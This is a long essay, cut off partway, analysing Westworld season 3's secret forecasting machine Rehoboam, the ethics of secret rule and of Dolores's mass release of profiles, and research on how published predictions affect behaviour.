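Jean Mi did more than anyone to design the order, and he is also its best-known prisoner. The season includes little about what he did wrong. Serac says that Jean Mi was impulsive and no longer fitted the world, and Signal Horizon reports that Serac also blames radiation for making these impulses worse. Dolores says that Jean Mi was schizophrenic. TV Obsessive complains that two more sentences of narration could have explained why he didn't fit into a structure he had created, and Signal Horizon complains that the scene in the cells relies on stereotypes of mental illness. Both complaints are fair. Viewers are meant to be horrified by the category he was put in, but the show's writers filled that category mostly with signs of illness.

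According to The Spool, the frozen body of Serac's brother, Jean Mi, lies at the centre of Solomon's mainframe. Solomon also speaks with his voice. Before Serac confined him, Jean Mi had asked Solomon for a strategy of his own, and Dolores now has Solomon update it for Caleb.

Caleb passed through the same programme and also worked for it. His memories of the war in Crimea are accurate up to the drone strike that killed most of his unit. He and Francis were then honourably discharged and went home, where they took jobs through Rico, an app Serac controls. Serac used it to keep crime within limits and to have outliers catch other outliers. They could do this unknowingly because Rico divides each crime into small paid tasks. Caleb made his delivery to Connells without knowing whom it was meant to kill, and he could likewise kidnap someone without learning where the victim went.

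The last of those victims was Whitman, who worked for the company that made the drugs soldiers took to dull their emotions and memories. He had asked too many questions. When nobody came to collect him, he told Caleb that the system would probably pay one partner to kill the other, and that it usually chose the one with more to lose. Francis and Caleb each got an offer to kill the other. Both men drew their guns, Caleb fired first, and then he shot Whitman too.

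The system probably didn't need to know whether Caleb or Francis would win. Both were armed, and the offers gave each man a good reason to shoot first, since he knew the other might have been paid to shoot him. Either way, there would be one fewer witness, and reconditioning could deal with the survivor. In Caleb's edited memories, Francis dies in Crimea and Whitman leads a band of insurgents. Den of Geek puts Caleb's treatment before his work for Rico, but the treatment made him forget the killing, so at least part of it must have come after he killed Francis.

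The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* observes that Serac sees people as just another version of hosts. Like the hosts, Caleb lost his memory of a violent death and went back to his loop. The app kept offering him work, and he was still taking it when he met Dolores.

### Could Serac announce his rule?

Serac believes that he is protecting people from themselves. Paternalism means interfering with someone against their will, or without asking, on the grounds that it is good for them. Barría-Rodríguez calls Serac's outlook radically paternalistic because it assumes that people can't develop mature judgement, and treats it as the opposite of John Stuart Mill's. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force him to do something, though preventing harm to others can be.

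Paternalism describes Serac's attitude to humanity as a whole better than his treatment of individuals. Sending a man to war in the hope that he will die isn't for the man's own good. Keeping Caleb out of a good job protects the employer's investment. Reconditioning comes closest to paternalism, since Serac says it helps the patient, but he would presumably do it even if it didn't. A better defence would be that he is preventing harm to others, which Mill accepts as a reason for coercion, but he would need evidence about each person he locks up.

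Barría-Rodríguez also compares Serac to Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, and quotes Lee's 1986 remarks defending government interference in who people's neighbours were, how much noise they made, how they spat and what language they used. Unlike Serac, Lee said this in public, to the people he was interfering with, and they could argue with him, at least in principle.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it couldn't make his rule public. He reasoned that if I have to hide my rule because everybody would resist it, they would resist because it threatens everybody with injustice. Serac's rule would be roughly that a forecast people can't see will decide their work and families, and that he will freeze anyone he can't forecast. Serac himself says that telling people would end in disaster,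 so his rule fails Kant's test.

People sometimes resist for bad reasons. If a central bank announces that it is lending to a sound bank in difficulty, frightened depositors may start a run, even though the loan involves no injustice. The test still allows secrecy in particular cases like this, because it applies to the rule, and the central bank can announce beforehand that it sometimes makes such loans in secret and will publish them later. Police forces can do the same with undercover work. Serac could perhaps announce that Incite's forecasts guide hiring, and many people might grumble and accept it. But everyone would have good reason to resist the rule about freezing people, because anyone could turn out to be hard to predict.

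Kant saw that passing his publicity test proves little, since a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. He also used the test to condemn rebellion, because rebels can't announce an uprising without wrecking it. Dolores would fail for the same reason. That may count against her, but it seems more likely that the test is too hard on people who have no open way to object, especially when their ruler is in hiding.

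In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines citizens choosing their society's basic rules without knowing what position they will have in it, and on the understanding that everyone will know the rules. To choose Rehoboam, they would have to be willing to live under it as Caleb or Jean Mi, knowing what it did to them. It is hard to see why they would take that risk if a less drastic arrangement were available. Thaler and Sunstein, the best-known advocates of nudging, take from Rawls the principle that a government should not adopt a policy it couldn't defend publicly, so they would reject Rehoboam for its secrecy as well as for the options it removes.

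### The case for keeping morality secret

The classic argument on Serac's side comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) Sidgwick argued that it can be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, because publicity has effects of its own. For example, a doctor's well-judged lie might spare a patient pain, but if everyone knew that doctors lied whenever they thought it best, nobody would believe them. Sidgwick accepted the awkward consequence that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended him in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), and the argument is hard to fault if one accepts that only consequences matter.

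Bernard Williams called this kind of secret rule "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. An elite works out what is best, and the people it governs follow simpler rules without knowing why. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams hoped instead for a society whose ethical life does not depend on its members misunderstanding how it works. A follower of Sidgwick can reply that such openness is only one good among others, and that people who never find out don't suffer from the misunderstanding. They disagree about whether deceiving someone for a good end wrongs him even when he feels nothing, and neither side is likely to persuade the other with examples.

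The argument made by Sidgwick's followers works only if the elite has judged the consequences correctly, and a secret elite like Serac's has few ways to discover that it hasn't. Serac killed Dempsey after Dempsey told him he had gone too far, and Rico sent two men to kidnap Whitman after he asked questions. Serac's treatment fails nine times in ten, which would be a scandal in any hospital with outside inspectors, but only Serac, who ordered it, has both the knowledge and the power to stop it.

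### Whether the system needs its secrecy

Serac would answer that he has no choice, because every scenario in which the public learns the truth ends in extinction. /Film found it unclear how disclosure would cause extinction, and the episode doesn't really explain it. Serac would also lose everything if people found out, and he makes the claim while justifying a murder he has already prepared. Even if he reports the projections honestly, they concern a public that suddenly learns of years of deception, and don't necessarily show how people would have reacted to a system that had been open from the start.

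Forecasting doesn't require secrecy. A self-consistent forecast, such as the 30% in the hiring example, could be just as stable if published. Obedience doesn't always require secrecy either, since the president of Brazil knows who gives him orders and still follows them. Serac could have published each person's profile along with a way to appeal. He would have lost some control, because people who know that a forecast is holding them back can look for a way around it, and the machine would have had to predict those attempts too.

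The outlier programme does need secrecy. Kidnappers who knew what they were doing might refuse, families would look for relatives recorded as dead, and Caleb can't go on believing his false memories once somebody tells him they are false. Serac's position also needs secrecy, since he holds no office and nobody elected him. Secrecy is therefore necessary for the parts of the system that are hardest to defend, but it seems to be only a preference for much of the rest.

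### What human rights law would say

Sarah Zarmsky, then a doctoral researcher in human rights, wrote about the season in *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium* in 2021. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty binding on the states that have joined it, both forbid arbitrary interference with privacy. Zarmsky says that using personal data isn't arbitrary if it rests on free, specific, informed and unambiguous consent, or on another legitimate basis laid down in law. She finds neither in *Westworld*. The park's guests never discuss consent, and she infers from people's violent reactions to their profiles that they didn't know anyone was using their data.

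The second inference is weaker than the first, because people who knew that Incite collected data could still be shocked by what was in their own files. Zarmsky also places the release at the end of the season, though it happens in episode 5 of eight. She suggests that human rights law may not exist in the show's world, or that everyone ignores it. Incite began collecting data before the show's privacy laws existed, so the collection might have been legal at the time, but that wouldn't mean people consented to everything Rehoboam later did with the data.

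Zarmsky's argument about arbitrariness doesn't depend on consent. Rehoboam restricts people's opportunities partly because of characteristics they share with a group, such as social class. She objects that this is discriminatory, treats a correlation as a cause, and ignores what the individual might choose. The restrictions interfere with the free development of one's personality, which the Universal Declaration also protects, and constant monitoring discourages people from speaking freely. Because Incite is a company, she also cites the United Nations' guiding principles on business, under which firms should identify and limit the harm they do to human rights, though nobody at Incite ever discusses this.

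An interference also needs a legitimate aim. Zarmsky expects Serac to reply that his aim was to save humanity, and thinks a human rights court would probably reject this as extremely vague. Serac, who saw Paris destroyed, could instead name preventing another nuclear attack as his aim, which any court would accept as legitimate. The court would then ask whether he had to control everybody's marriage and career to achieve it, or whether less control would have been enough.

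Serac's best legal argument would be that there is an emergency. The Covenant lets states suspend some rights, including privacy, when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only if they have officially proclaimed it. Serac can't proclaim his, because he thinks telling people would kill them all. The outliers would have a case even in a proclaimed emergency, because the Covenant forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent, and states can't suspend that rule.

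## What the release tells people and the disorder that follows

Serac believes humanity will die out if people learn the truth about Rehoboam. In "Genre" (episode 5), Dolores sends every person on Earth their own profile.

To do so, she needs Liam Dempsey Jr.'s private key. She and Caleb are taking him across Los Angeles when Serac's gunmen find them. Their driverless car pulls over because of an Amber Alert, the American alarm for abducted children. According to The Ringer, Liam hands over the key only when the gunmen are close enough to kill him. The key gives Dolores control of Incite's systems, including the car. After a chase, Ash and Giggles, two of Caleb's criminal acquaintances, rescue them, and the group escapes into the subway.

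The Connells copy is holding Bernard prisoner at Incite's headquarters. He shows Bernard the machine, calls it the humans' god, and says they use it to see the future and to make it. He remarks that the right information at the right time can be "deadlier than any weapon".

On the train, Liam argues against the release. He says there are things people shouldn't know about themselves, and Jaworski reports his warning that many would kill themselves or each other. He adds that all of society runs on hope. Caleb calls it false hope and answers with a story from the war, which The Spool's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Recap* recounts. He used to trap rats in a drum of water. In shallow water they drowned at once, but in deeper water they struggled for hours because they thought they could climb out. He tells Liam he would rather live in chaos than in a world Liam controls. The story is a poor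 argument for the release, since knowing the truth would not have helped the rats escape.

Then the passengers look at their phones. According to Jaworski, they learn how their own character and that of their loved ones has been judged, whether they may marry or have children, what other people think of them, and how and when they will probably die. One man learns that his colleagues find him "loud" and "flaky". Doux Reviews (2020) also describes a man, perhaps the same one, who reads that he has narcissistic personality disorder, and a mother who reads that her little girl will probably kill herself as a young woman.

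At first only the people in the carriage seem to have received anything. Stamp, in *Westworld Ep 5 excites with “movie marathon” drug and Michael Mann-like action*, points out that viewers learn the scale of it only when the group comes up to the street. There they find hijacked cars, fights, broken windows and overturned planters. Liam says people have already gone back to their "base selves". Outside Incite, Bernard and Stubbs see an explosion overhead and a crowd panicking and rioting below, as Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Review* describes it. (The Ringer has Bernard say that Dolores has taken people "off their loops", while The Spool gives the line to her. Den of Geek has Bernard explaining the scene to Stubbs, which fits The Ringer's version better.)

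The group takes Liam to the shore where, according to the forecast, Caleb will die. Dolores has no more use for Liam, and Caleb can't decide what to do with him. Ash, angry about what Incite has been doing, shoots Liam. Stamp spotted a man in the background of one camera shot, standing ankle-deep in the sea and looking out. Serac later appears to Dolores as a hologram at an airfield and says he would sacrifice much more to protect his kind. She replies, "It's time everyone woke up," and walks through him.

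### The therapist, the clinic and the riots

In "Decoherence" (episode 6), William is in a private session with his therapist when she gets a phone notification that her profile is ready to view. She reads it while he talks. According to Westworld Wiki's *Decoherence*, the forecast is that she will lose her licence within two years, and that she is at risk of opioid addiction and of affairs with her patients. Her husband has also sent a message saying that he has taken the children and that she must not contact them. She apologises to William and leaves. Later, as two men walk William back to his room in a straitjacket, he sees her hang herself over her desk, but the men don't notice.

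By then, half the clinic's staff have disappeared, and one of the remaining technicians complains that the place isn't safe. The remaining staff put William into a virtual therapy session and forget about him. He stays there, presumably for days, until Bernard and Stubbs wake him.

In San Francisco, the Hale copy leads her son past a crashed driverless car to the flat of his father, Jake. The Spool noted bodies falling from buildings behind her. Jake hasn't opened his profile, and he thinks people should choose the future, not a machine. Barría-Rodríguez lists mass suicides, looting, vandalism, killings and collapsing share prices, most of which the episode covers in one brief scene. The fall in share prices makes sense because businesses have relied on Incite's forecasts and now don't know whether they still can.

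By "Crisis Theory" (episode 8), cars are burning in Los Angeles, and riot police are on the streets with a robot that fires tear gas. Police have barricaded the Incite building. Ash wants to cut off the city's power. When rioters break through the barriers and attack the police, Caleb slips past and heads for the building, and Giggles is shot on the way. At the end of the episode, after Rehoboam has erased itself, Caleb and Maeve look out over the city, where many fires are burning.

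### What people are reacting to

People can learn from the release that the system exists, what it predicts about them, and what it has already done to them. A person could learn one of these without the others. Jake knows that the system exists but has chosen not to find out what it predicts about him. Caleb had felt its effects for years before the release without knowing that it existed.

| Who reacts | What they have learned | What they do |
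| --- | --- | --- |
| Man on the train (episode 5) | What his colleagues think of him | Reads on, in visible pain |
| Mother on the train (episode 5) | What the system expects of her daughter | Looks horrified |
| People in the street (episode 5) | The episode doesn't specify | Fight, smash windows, hijack cars |
| Ash (episode 5) | What the system has done, and that Liam's family owned it | Shoots Liam |
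| Therapist (episode 6) | What the system expects of her | Kills herself after her husband leaves |
| Jake (episode 6) | That the system exists | Leaves his profile unread |
| Rioters near Incite (episode 8) | Probably that the system exists and has controlled them | Attack the police |

The man on the train doesn't fit any of the three, because his colleagues' opinions are neither a forecast nor something Rehoboam did to him. They would have hurt him just as much if he had overheard them in a lift.

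The people who despair have mostly read forecasts. Those who turn violent are harder to interpret, because viewers rarely see what they have read. Liam thinks the violence shows what they are really like. Doux Reviews suggests that they have realised something controls their lives and are rebelling to prove they have a choice. Many people also loot when the police are busy, whatever they have just learned. A smashed shop window in episode 5 fits all of these explanations. The crowd in episode 8 is better evidence for the Doux Reviews explanation, because its members are fighting the police who guard the company responsible.

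The profiles are least helpful about what the system has already done. Someone can learn from his profile that he isn't allowed to have children, but a man who reads that he will probably kill himself wouldn't necessarily connect this prediction with the jobs he didn't get. Dolores had to explain the connection to Caleb in person, at the pier, and nobody explains it to the passengers.

### Whether the truth caused the chaos

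Much of what people read wasn't established truth, so their reaction doesn't confirm Liam's prediction that they couldn't bear the truth. It was true that Incite had collected their data and that the machine had steered their lives. But the prediction that the therapist would lose her licence proved false because she died first.

Her husband seems to leave her at least partly over things she may never do, and employers treated Caleb the same way. Before the release, only institutions and a few privileged people like Liam could act on someone's forecast, but now spouses can too. It isn't clear how he saw her forecast. Westworld Wiki describes her profile as public by this point, and the mother on the train could read about her daughter, so the release evidently gave people more than their own files.

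The way people get the news probably makes it worse. Den of Geek observes that people usually ask someone to sit down before giving them bad news, and don't shout it across a crowded subway. The therapist gets her news at work, in front of a patient, with no colleague to talk to. Everyone else gets theirs at the same time, so the people who might have comforted her are busy reading their own. Even someone who reads nothing can suffer when others stop doing their jobs, as William does.

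Serac also takes advantage of the confusion. In episode 6 his men murder a Delos board member in broad daylight, and he assures the Hale copy that the chaos will cover it up. Later they blow up Jake and his son. Among the deaths the episode focuses on, only the therapist's results from someone reading a profile, and most of the others are part of the fight over Delos. The release made it easier for Serac to get away with killings he already had reasons to carry out.

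### How much of the disorder Dolores paid for

The critic Abigail Nussbaum goes further in *Deus Ex*, a post on her blog Wrong Questions. She reads the violence and destruction as "false flag operations" (attacks staged to look like someone else's work) that Dolores funds and directs as cover for reaching Rehoboam.

Episode 8 supports part of this. According to Westworld Wiki's *Crisis Theory*, a group of armed allies meets Dolores and Caleb in Los Angeles, calls him "Sir" and offers to take him somewhere safe. Dolores is directing them through Rico, the crime app, and the virtual assistant that has been guiding Caleb since he reached the city. She tells him he is their leader. When the Hale copy gives a signal and another group attacks, Dolores uses the assistant to bribe a sniper to shoot the attackers and then leave. Hired men later find Caleb in the riot and try to take him to Incite.

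Dolores pays for an escort and a sniper, and perhaps for more. Somebody may have hired Ash to cut the power, and the crowd breaks through the barriers at a convenient moment for Caleb. But Westworld Wiki's account doesn't mention anyone paying the crowd, and the Hale copy is responsible for some of the shooting in the city.

The earlier disorder is even harder to explain as a staged operation. In episode 5, people are fighting in the street within minutes of the release. Dolores could have hired some of them beforehand, though nothing in the episode suggests it. She can't have hired the therapist or the people falling from buildings. Nussbaum is right that Dolores uses the riots as cover, but the season shows a real riot with some paid fighters in it.

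Dolores still bears some blame, because Liam had told her what would happen and she went ahead. People who riot because of what she sent them are useful to her whether or not she pays them.

### Who received bad news

The Ringer wrote that the profiles in episode 5 showed a bleak future for everybody. A week later, The Ringer's *Whose Side Is Charlotte on?* (2020) asked whether anyone had received a positive one. Barría-Rodríguez writes that half of the world's population got no bad news. He describes them as the productive half, whom the system rewarded, and asks whether those it failed have any right to destroy an order that works for others.

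He cites episodes 7 and 8 for the figure but quotes no line from either, although he quotes the older machine, Solomon, at length on other matters. Westworld Wiki's scene-by-scene account of episode 8 doesn't include the figure. He may have inferred it from how the system sorts people, so the exact number is too uncertain to base an argument on.

The general idea is reasonable, though. CBR explains that the machine removes obstacles for people it rates as having potential. Nussbaum concludes that successful people should therefore find only good things in their profiles, and she complains that nobody in the show points this out. Her main example is the therapist, who got into medical school even though the machine predicted that she would abuse drugs and sleep with patients.

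There are a few possible answers. The forecast might have been better when she applied, since Rehoboam revises its forecasts. She may also have qualified before the machine influenced people's careers. If the story takes place in 2058 and she is 45, she was already 26 when the Solomon build began in 2039. And Rehoboam's purpose is to keep society stable, so it might allow a therapist who is likely to ruin her own life, as long as she is unlikely to start a revolution. But that is hard to reconcile with a system that keeps Caleb out of better jobs because of a risk to himself. The season doesn't offer any of these answers, so Nussbaum has found a real gap in the writing.

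She goes too far in saying that successful people would find only good things. Their profiles still contain the probable dates of their deaths. Like Caleb, they were told they lived in a meritocracy, but those whose obstacles disappeared may also discover that they owe their careers partly to the machine.

People could also be upset by other people's profiles. Suppose half of all profiles contain bad news, and each person sees their own and those of three relatives. If the bad profiles were spread at random, only one person in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) would see no bad news. The share would be higher than that because bad profiles would run in families, since Rehoboam counts things like his mother's illness against Caleb. But even if Barría-Rodríguez is right, the share who saw nothing upsetting could be far below half.

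The disorder is weak evidence of what proportion of people received bad news. In a city of four million, 1% of residents is 40,000 people, enough for a very large riot even if everyone else received excellent news and stayed indoors.

### A right to know, or a weapon

When Caleb has doubts about the release, Dolores tells him, "People have a right to know," and reminds him that he wanted to know too. Jaworski thinks Dolores wants to give people back their free will so that they can write their own stories. Dolores had discovered that others had written her own life, and she would say that she "woke up" in the park. In its review of the finale, Doux Reviews was pleased that she really did want to free humanity.

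The Connells copy's mind is a copy of Dolores's, so his remark about weapons can't be dismissed as someone else's opinion. She may sincerely want both to help people understand their situation and to overwhelm an enemy, just as a government that publishes an enemy's war crimes may care about the victims and also want to win the war. But the two motives call for different kinds of release. To help people understand, she would explain how the forecasts affect their lives and who is behind them. Instead, she sends everything at once, with no warning, as someone trying to overwhelm an enemy would. By Jaworski's description, the profiles cover the reader and the people close to them. That description doesn't include Serac's name or the outliers he has frozen.

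A right to know also doesn't oblige anyone to look. Jake doesn't open his profile, so Den of Geek's review is too strong when it opens by saying that the people in *Westworld* no longer have a choice about seeing their fate. But he can't stop anyone else from reading about him, and the therapist would have faced a different decision about reading her profile if her husband hadn't already made his.

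### Other ways to disclose

Dolores could have announced the system first and let people absorb that before they saw any forecasts. Delay would have been risky, because Serac's men were chasing her, he gave orders to presidents, and he had killed Dempsey Sr. to keep the secret. A month of public education would have given him a month to cut off her access and discredit her. But she could have sent a short message explaining what Incite had done as quickly as she sent the profiles, so her hurry is a better explanation for the single broadcast than for what she put in it.

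A harder problem is that people could dismiss an announcement as a hoax. The profiles prove that the system exists because they contain things a hoaxer couldn't know. Dolores had won Caleb's trust this way at the diner, by showing him the record of his past before any forecast. She could have sent each person only their records and any decisions the system had made about their work or family, without the forecasts. That would have proved that the system existed and shown people much of what it had done to them, and the mother on the train would not have read the forecast of her daughter's death.

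People could then have requested their own forecasts, roughly as Germany let people apply to see their own East German secret police files. Those who wanted to know could have chosen when to look and who should be with them, and Jake could have continued not to look. But employers would still have had everybody's forecasts, so people who preferred not to know theirs would have been the easiest to steer. To prevent this, Dolores would also have had to cut off the employers' access. In the meantime, she would have been keeping everyone's secrets herself, which she had just denounced Serac for doing.

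A right to contest a profile would have been the most useful remedy for people like Caleb, but it was also the one Dolores was least able to provide, because it requires someone to hear appeals and employers to obey the rulings. While Serac controlled Incite, an appeal would have gone to the same people who made the decision.

Some parts of a profile are much easier to contest than others. If the records put a man in the wrong war, he can produce his service papers. If an employer turned him down because of the machine, he can ask for a new interview. A forecast about the next two years is harder to contest because nobody has evidence from those years yet. The therapist could have shown that she had never taken an opioid or touched a patient, and the machine could still have predicted that she would. At best, a tribunal could have forbidden her licensing board and others to act on the prediction,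 but it couldn't have forbidden her husband to leave.

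## What happens when people read forecasts about themselves

Rehoboam's forecast for William's therapist failed on the day she read it. Long before the show, philosophers and economists were arguing about whether a forecast of someone's actions can stay true once that person has read it.

### The book of life

In his 1968 article "Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life", the American philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines finding a dusty library book with his own name as its title. Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) quotes the story at length. The book describes his childhood accurately, and its entry for 2:36 that afternoon says that he takes the book off the shelf. He decides to prove it wrong and turns to an entry eighteen minutes ahead, which reads "He is reading this sentence". He only has to avoid reading that sentence at that time.

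He closes the book, starts thinking about an old memory, and reopens the book at the passage about it, which should be safe because it comes earlier. He loses track of time. When he remembers his plan, he thinks the entry was for 3:19, sees that the time is already 3:21, and concludes that he has won. He looks for the entry to make sure and finds that it is for 3:21.

Goldman concluded only that everything we do might be determined in advance, since a world containing correct and readable predictions could look much like ours. The story shows that such a book is possible, but its predictions come true partly because this reader is absent-minded, and a more careful man would have left it shut until 3:22.

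Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a supplement to a philosophy textbook, replaces Goldman with a more stubborn reader, Fred Schmidlap, who resents the scientist who has written the book of his life. On Monday Fred reads that he will wear green socks on Tuesday, so he wears pink ones. The scientist might have foreseen this and written "pink", but then Fred would have worn green. No entry about the socks can be correct if Fred reads it in time to change them. The scientist can still know which socks Fred will choose, as long as he doesn't tell Fred.

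Fred's stubbornness doesn't prove that he has free will, because a very simple machine could do the same. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light that flashes whichever colour the forecaster didn't predict. If we write the forecast as f, with 0 for red and 1 for green, the box flashes 1 − f. A correct forecast would need f = 1 − f, so f would have to be ½, which is neither red nor green. A faster computer or more data won't help a forecaster who has to reveal the forecast before the box acts.

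Ismael also argues that no forecaster inside the universe could collect all the information needed to be certain. Nothing travels faster than light, so something that will affect an event next week may still be too far away for anyone here to have detected it. People like Fred are a bigger problem for Rehoboam's forecasts than this limit is.

### MacKay's breakfast

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay used this kind of unpredictability to define a voluntary act. If someone tells you that you are about to sneeze, he can be right whatever you think. If he tells you that you are about to choose porridge over prunes, he has only given you another chance to decide. He based his forecast on your brain as it was before you heard it. An observer who kept his forecasts from you might be right every time, but one who tries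 to allow for the effect of telling you must also allow for the effect of that allowance, and MacKay thought this would never end.

MacKay later described the difference more exactly by saying that a forecast has a claim on someone's "unconditional assent" if accepting the data and theory behind it commits him to believing it, whether he likes it or not. A footnote in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) gives the date of an eclipse as an example of a forecast with this claim on everyone. MacKay denied that any forecast of a person's own decision has this claim on that person.

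Christopher Tinker, who defends the argument, starts by assuming that every belief a man holds corresponds to something in his brain, so he can't change his mind without his brain changing too. A scientist then works out a complete description of the state the man's brain will soon be in. Onlookers would be right to believe the description and wrong to reject it, but the man would be wrong to believe it, because it describes his brain as it would be without that belief.

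John Thorp objected that a computer could give the man an adjusted description that already allows for his believing it. MacKay accepted that the man would be right to believe this version. But the description is correct only if he believes it, so he wouldn't be wrong to reject it either. Tinker seems right that Thorp missed this point, but it leaves MacKay with a modest claim. A reader could still believe adjusted forecasts all his life and find that every one came true.

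Another critic, William Hasker, argued that I am not free if a binding forecast of my action exists anywhere, even if I never see it. Rehoboam's accuracy depends on whether adjusted forecasts exist, not on this dispute about free will. MacKay's argument about endless allowances suggests that they don't exist, but economists had already shown that in many cases they do.

### A published figure that comes true

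The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts generally can't be accurate, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, proved that a correct public forecast can exist. They assumed that a tiny change in the published forecast never makes the outcome jump.

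Suppose that 60% of a company's staff will quit this year if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast of p leads managers to improve conditions, and the share who quit becomes 0.6 − 0.4p. If the company publishes 60%, only 36% quit. If it had published 36%, the managers would have worried less and 45.6% would have quit. Publishing 45.6% gives 41.8%, and publishing 41.8% gives 43.3%. Each correction is 0.4 times the size of the last, and they close in on the figure that confirms itself:

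p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so p = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 43%

Here the allowances go on forever, as MacKay thought, but they converge on a definite answer, which takes one line of algebra to find.

The general proof for a single figure is short. Let R(p) be the share who quit when the company publishes p. The forecast is correct when R(p) − p is 0. This difference can't be negative when p is 0, because a share can't be below 0, and it can't be positive when p is 100%, because a share can't be above 100%. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore be 0 for some p from 0 to 100%. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to many figures at once.

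Without continuity, there may be no correct figure. Suppose the owners raise everyone's pay if the company forecasts that 50% or more will quit, and then only 20% quit. If the forecast is below 50%, they do nothing and 60% quit. Any forecast the company publishes will therefore be wrong. Fred is an extreme case, because a yes-or-no forecast has only two possible values and he jumps from one to the other. If his chance of wearing green fell smoothly from 100% to 0% as the published chance rose, some percentage would be correct, but it might be 50%, which wouldn't help anyone predict which socks he will wear.

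Even when a correct figure exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If the managers in the example only half believe it and so react half as strongly, the share who quit is 0.6 − 0.2p and the correct figure is 50%. If the company published 43%, about 51% would quit.

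Palacio-Vera's own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private one is possible. Voters seem to include both kinds of people. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute some voters' shifts to the party leading in the polls to quick, shallow thinking, and other voters' shifts to the trailing party to a concern for fairness.

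Later work has both narrowed and extended the 1954 result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a forecaster who may choose between forecasts at random does not need to assume continuity and can find suitable forecasts efficiently.

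To see how randomness helps, suppose Fred wears green socks whenever the forecaster puts the chance of green below 50%, and pink socks whenever it is above 50%. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 49% or 51%. Fred wears green about half the time, and the average forecast is 50%. Anyone who treats 49% and 51% as practically the same will find no fault with the record. But nobody has learned anything about Fred's socks from these forecasts. The paper proves that forecasts which pass such tests can explain none of the variation in what people do.

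### What this means for Rehoboam's files

Rehoboam calculated its forecasts as if the people they described would never read them. Dolores released them unchanged, which is like publishing the 60% figure in the company example. The forecasts may have been very accurate while they were secret, but publishing them could still make them wrong.

The files also depend on each other. A forecast about a man's marriage accounts for his wife's behaviour, but not for her reading both of their files. To stay accurate after the release, the files would have had to account for how people would react when everyone read them at once. Rehoboam had hardly any examples of such reactions to learn from, because Serac kept the files secret.

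Some entries would be more likely than others to stay accurate after people read them. A forecast of an inherited disease is like MacKay's sneeze, since the reader can't decide not to have the disease. An entry that bars someone from having children will stay accurate for as long as somebody enforces it. Caleb's predicted suicide at one particular pier is much easier to prevent, because he can stay away from the pier and a friend who knows about the danger can help him.

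### Whether people live up to a forecast

Fred does the opposite of what he reads, but many people behave more like Palacio-Vera's trackers. In *Learning One's Genetic Risk Changes Physiology Independent of Actual Genetic Risk* (2019), Bradley Turnwald and colleagues tested people's genes, then randomly told them that they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene. In one experiment, 116 people ran on a treadmill. Those told that their genes limited their capacity for exercise did worse than those told the opposite, and their lungs performed differently, whatever their real genes were. In another, 107 people ate a meal, and what they were told about an appetite gene changed how full they felt and how their bodies responded to the food. In some comparisons, the made-up result had a bigger effect than the real gene.

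Something similar may happen with memory. Tara Lineweaver and colleagues (2014) studied 144 healthy older adults, some of whom knew whether they carried ε4, a version of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Carriers who knew rated their memory as worse than carriers who didn't, and did worse on a test of verbal memory. This is weaker evidence than Turnwald's because Lineweaver didn't randomly assign who learned their result, and people who already worried about their memory might have been more eager to find out.

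A dating site tried the same thing with an algorithm's forecasts about couples. In 2014 OkCupid revealed that it had told some pairs of users with a compatibility score of 30% that their score was 90%. When the site showed them the true score, a first message led to an exchange of at least four messages 10% of the time. When it showed them the false one, this rose to 17%, while pairs who really scored 90%, and knew it, managed 20%. Most of the difference between a bad match and a good one therefore appeared as soon as the users believed in it. (Four messages are a long way from a marriage, the kind of decision Rehoboam's files affect.)

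These effects are immediate, and lasting ones are harder to find. Gareth Hollands and colleagues (2016) reviewed 18 studies in which people received genetic estimates of their risk of disease. They found no clear effect on smoking, diet or exercise, even though many participants had good reason to prove the forecast wrong and a fairly obvious way to do it. For habits like these, R(p) may be nearly flat, so publishing a forecast would barely change its accuracy. Forecasts might have much more effect on sudden decisions, such as leaving a spouse or walking out of a job, but these studies didn't measure that.

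### People who learn of an illness in advance

The best evidence on whether such news harms people comes from medicine. The REVEAL trial (Green et al., 2009, *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*) recruited 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers randomly chose which participants would learn their version of the APOE gene, and measured everyone's anxiety, depression and distress about the test after six weeks, six months and a year.

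| Average score over the year | Learned their result | Did not learn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test | 6.9 | 7.5 |

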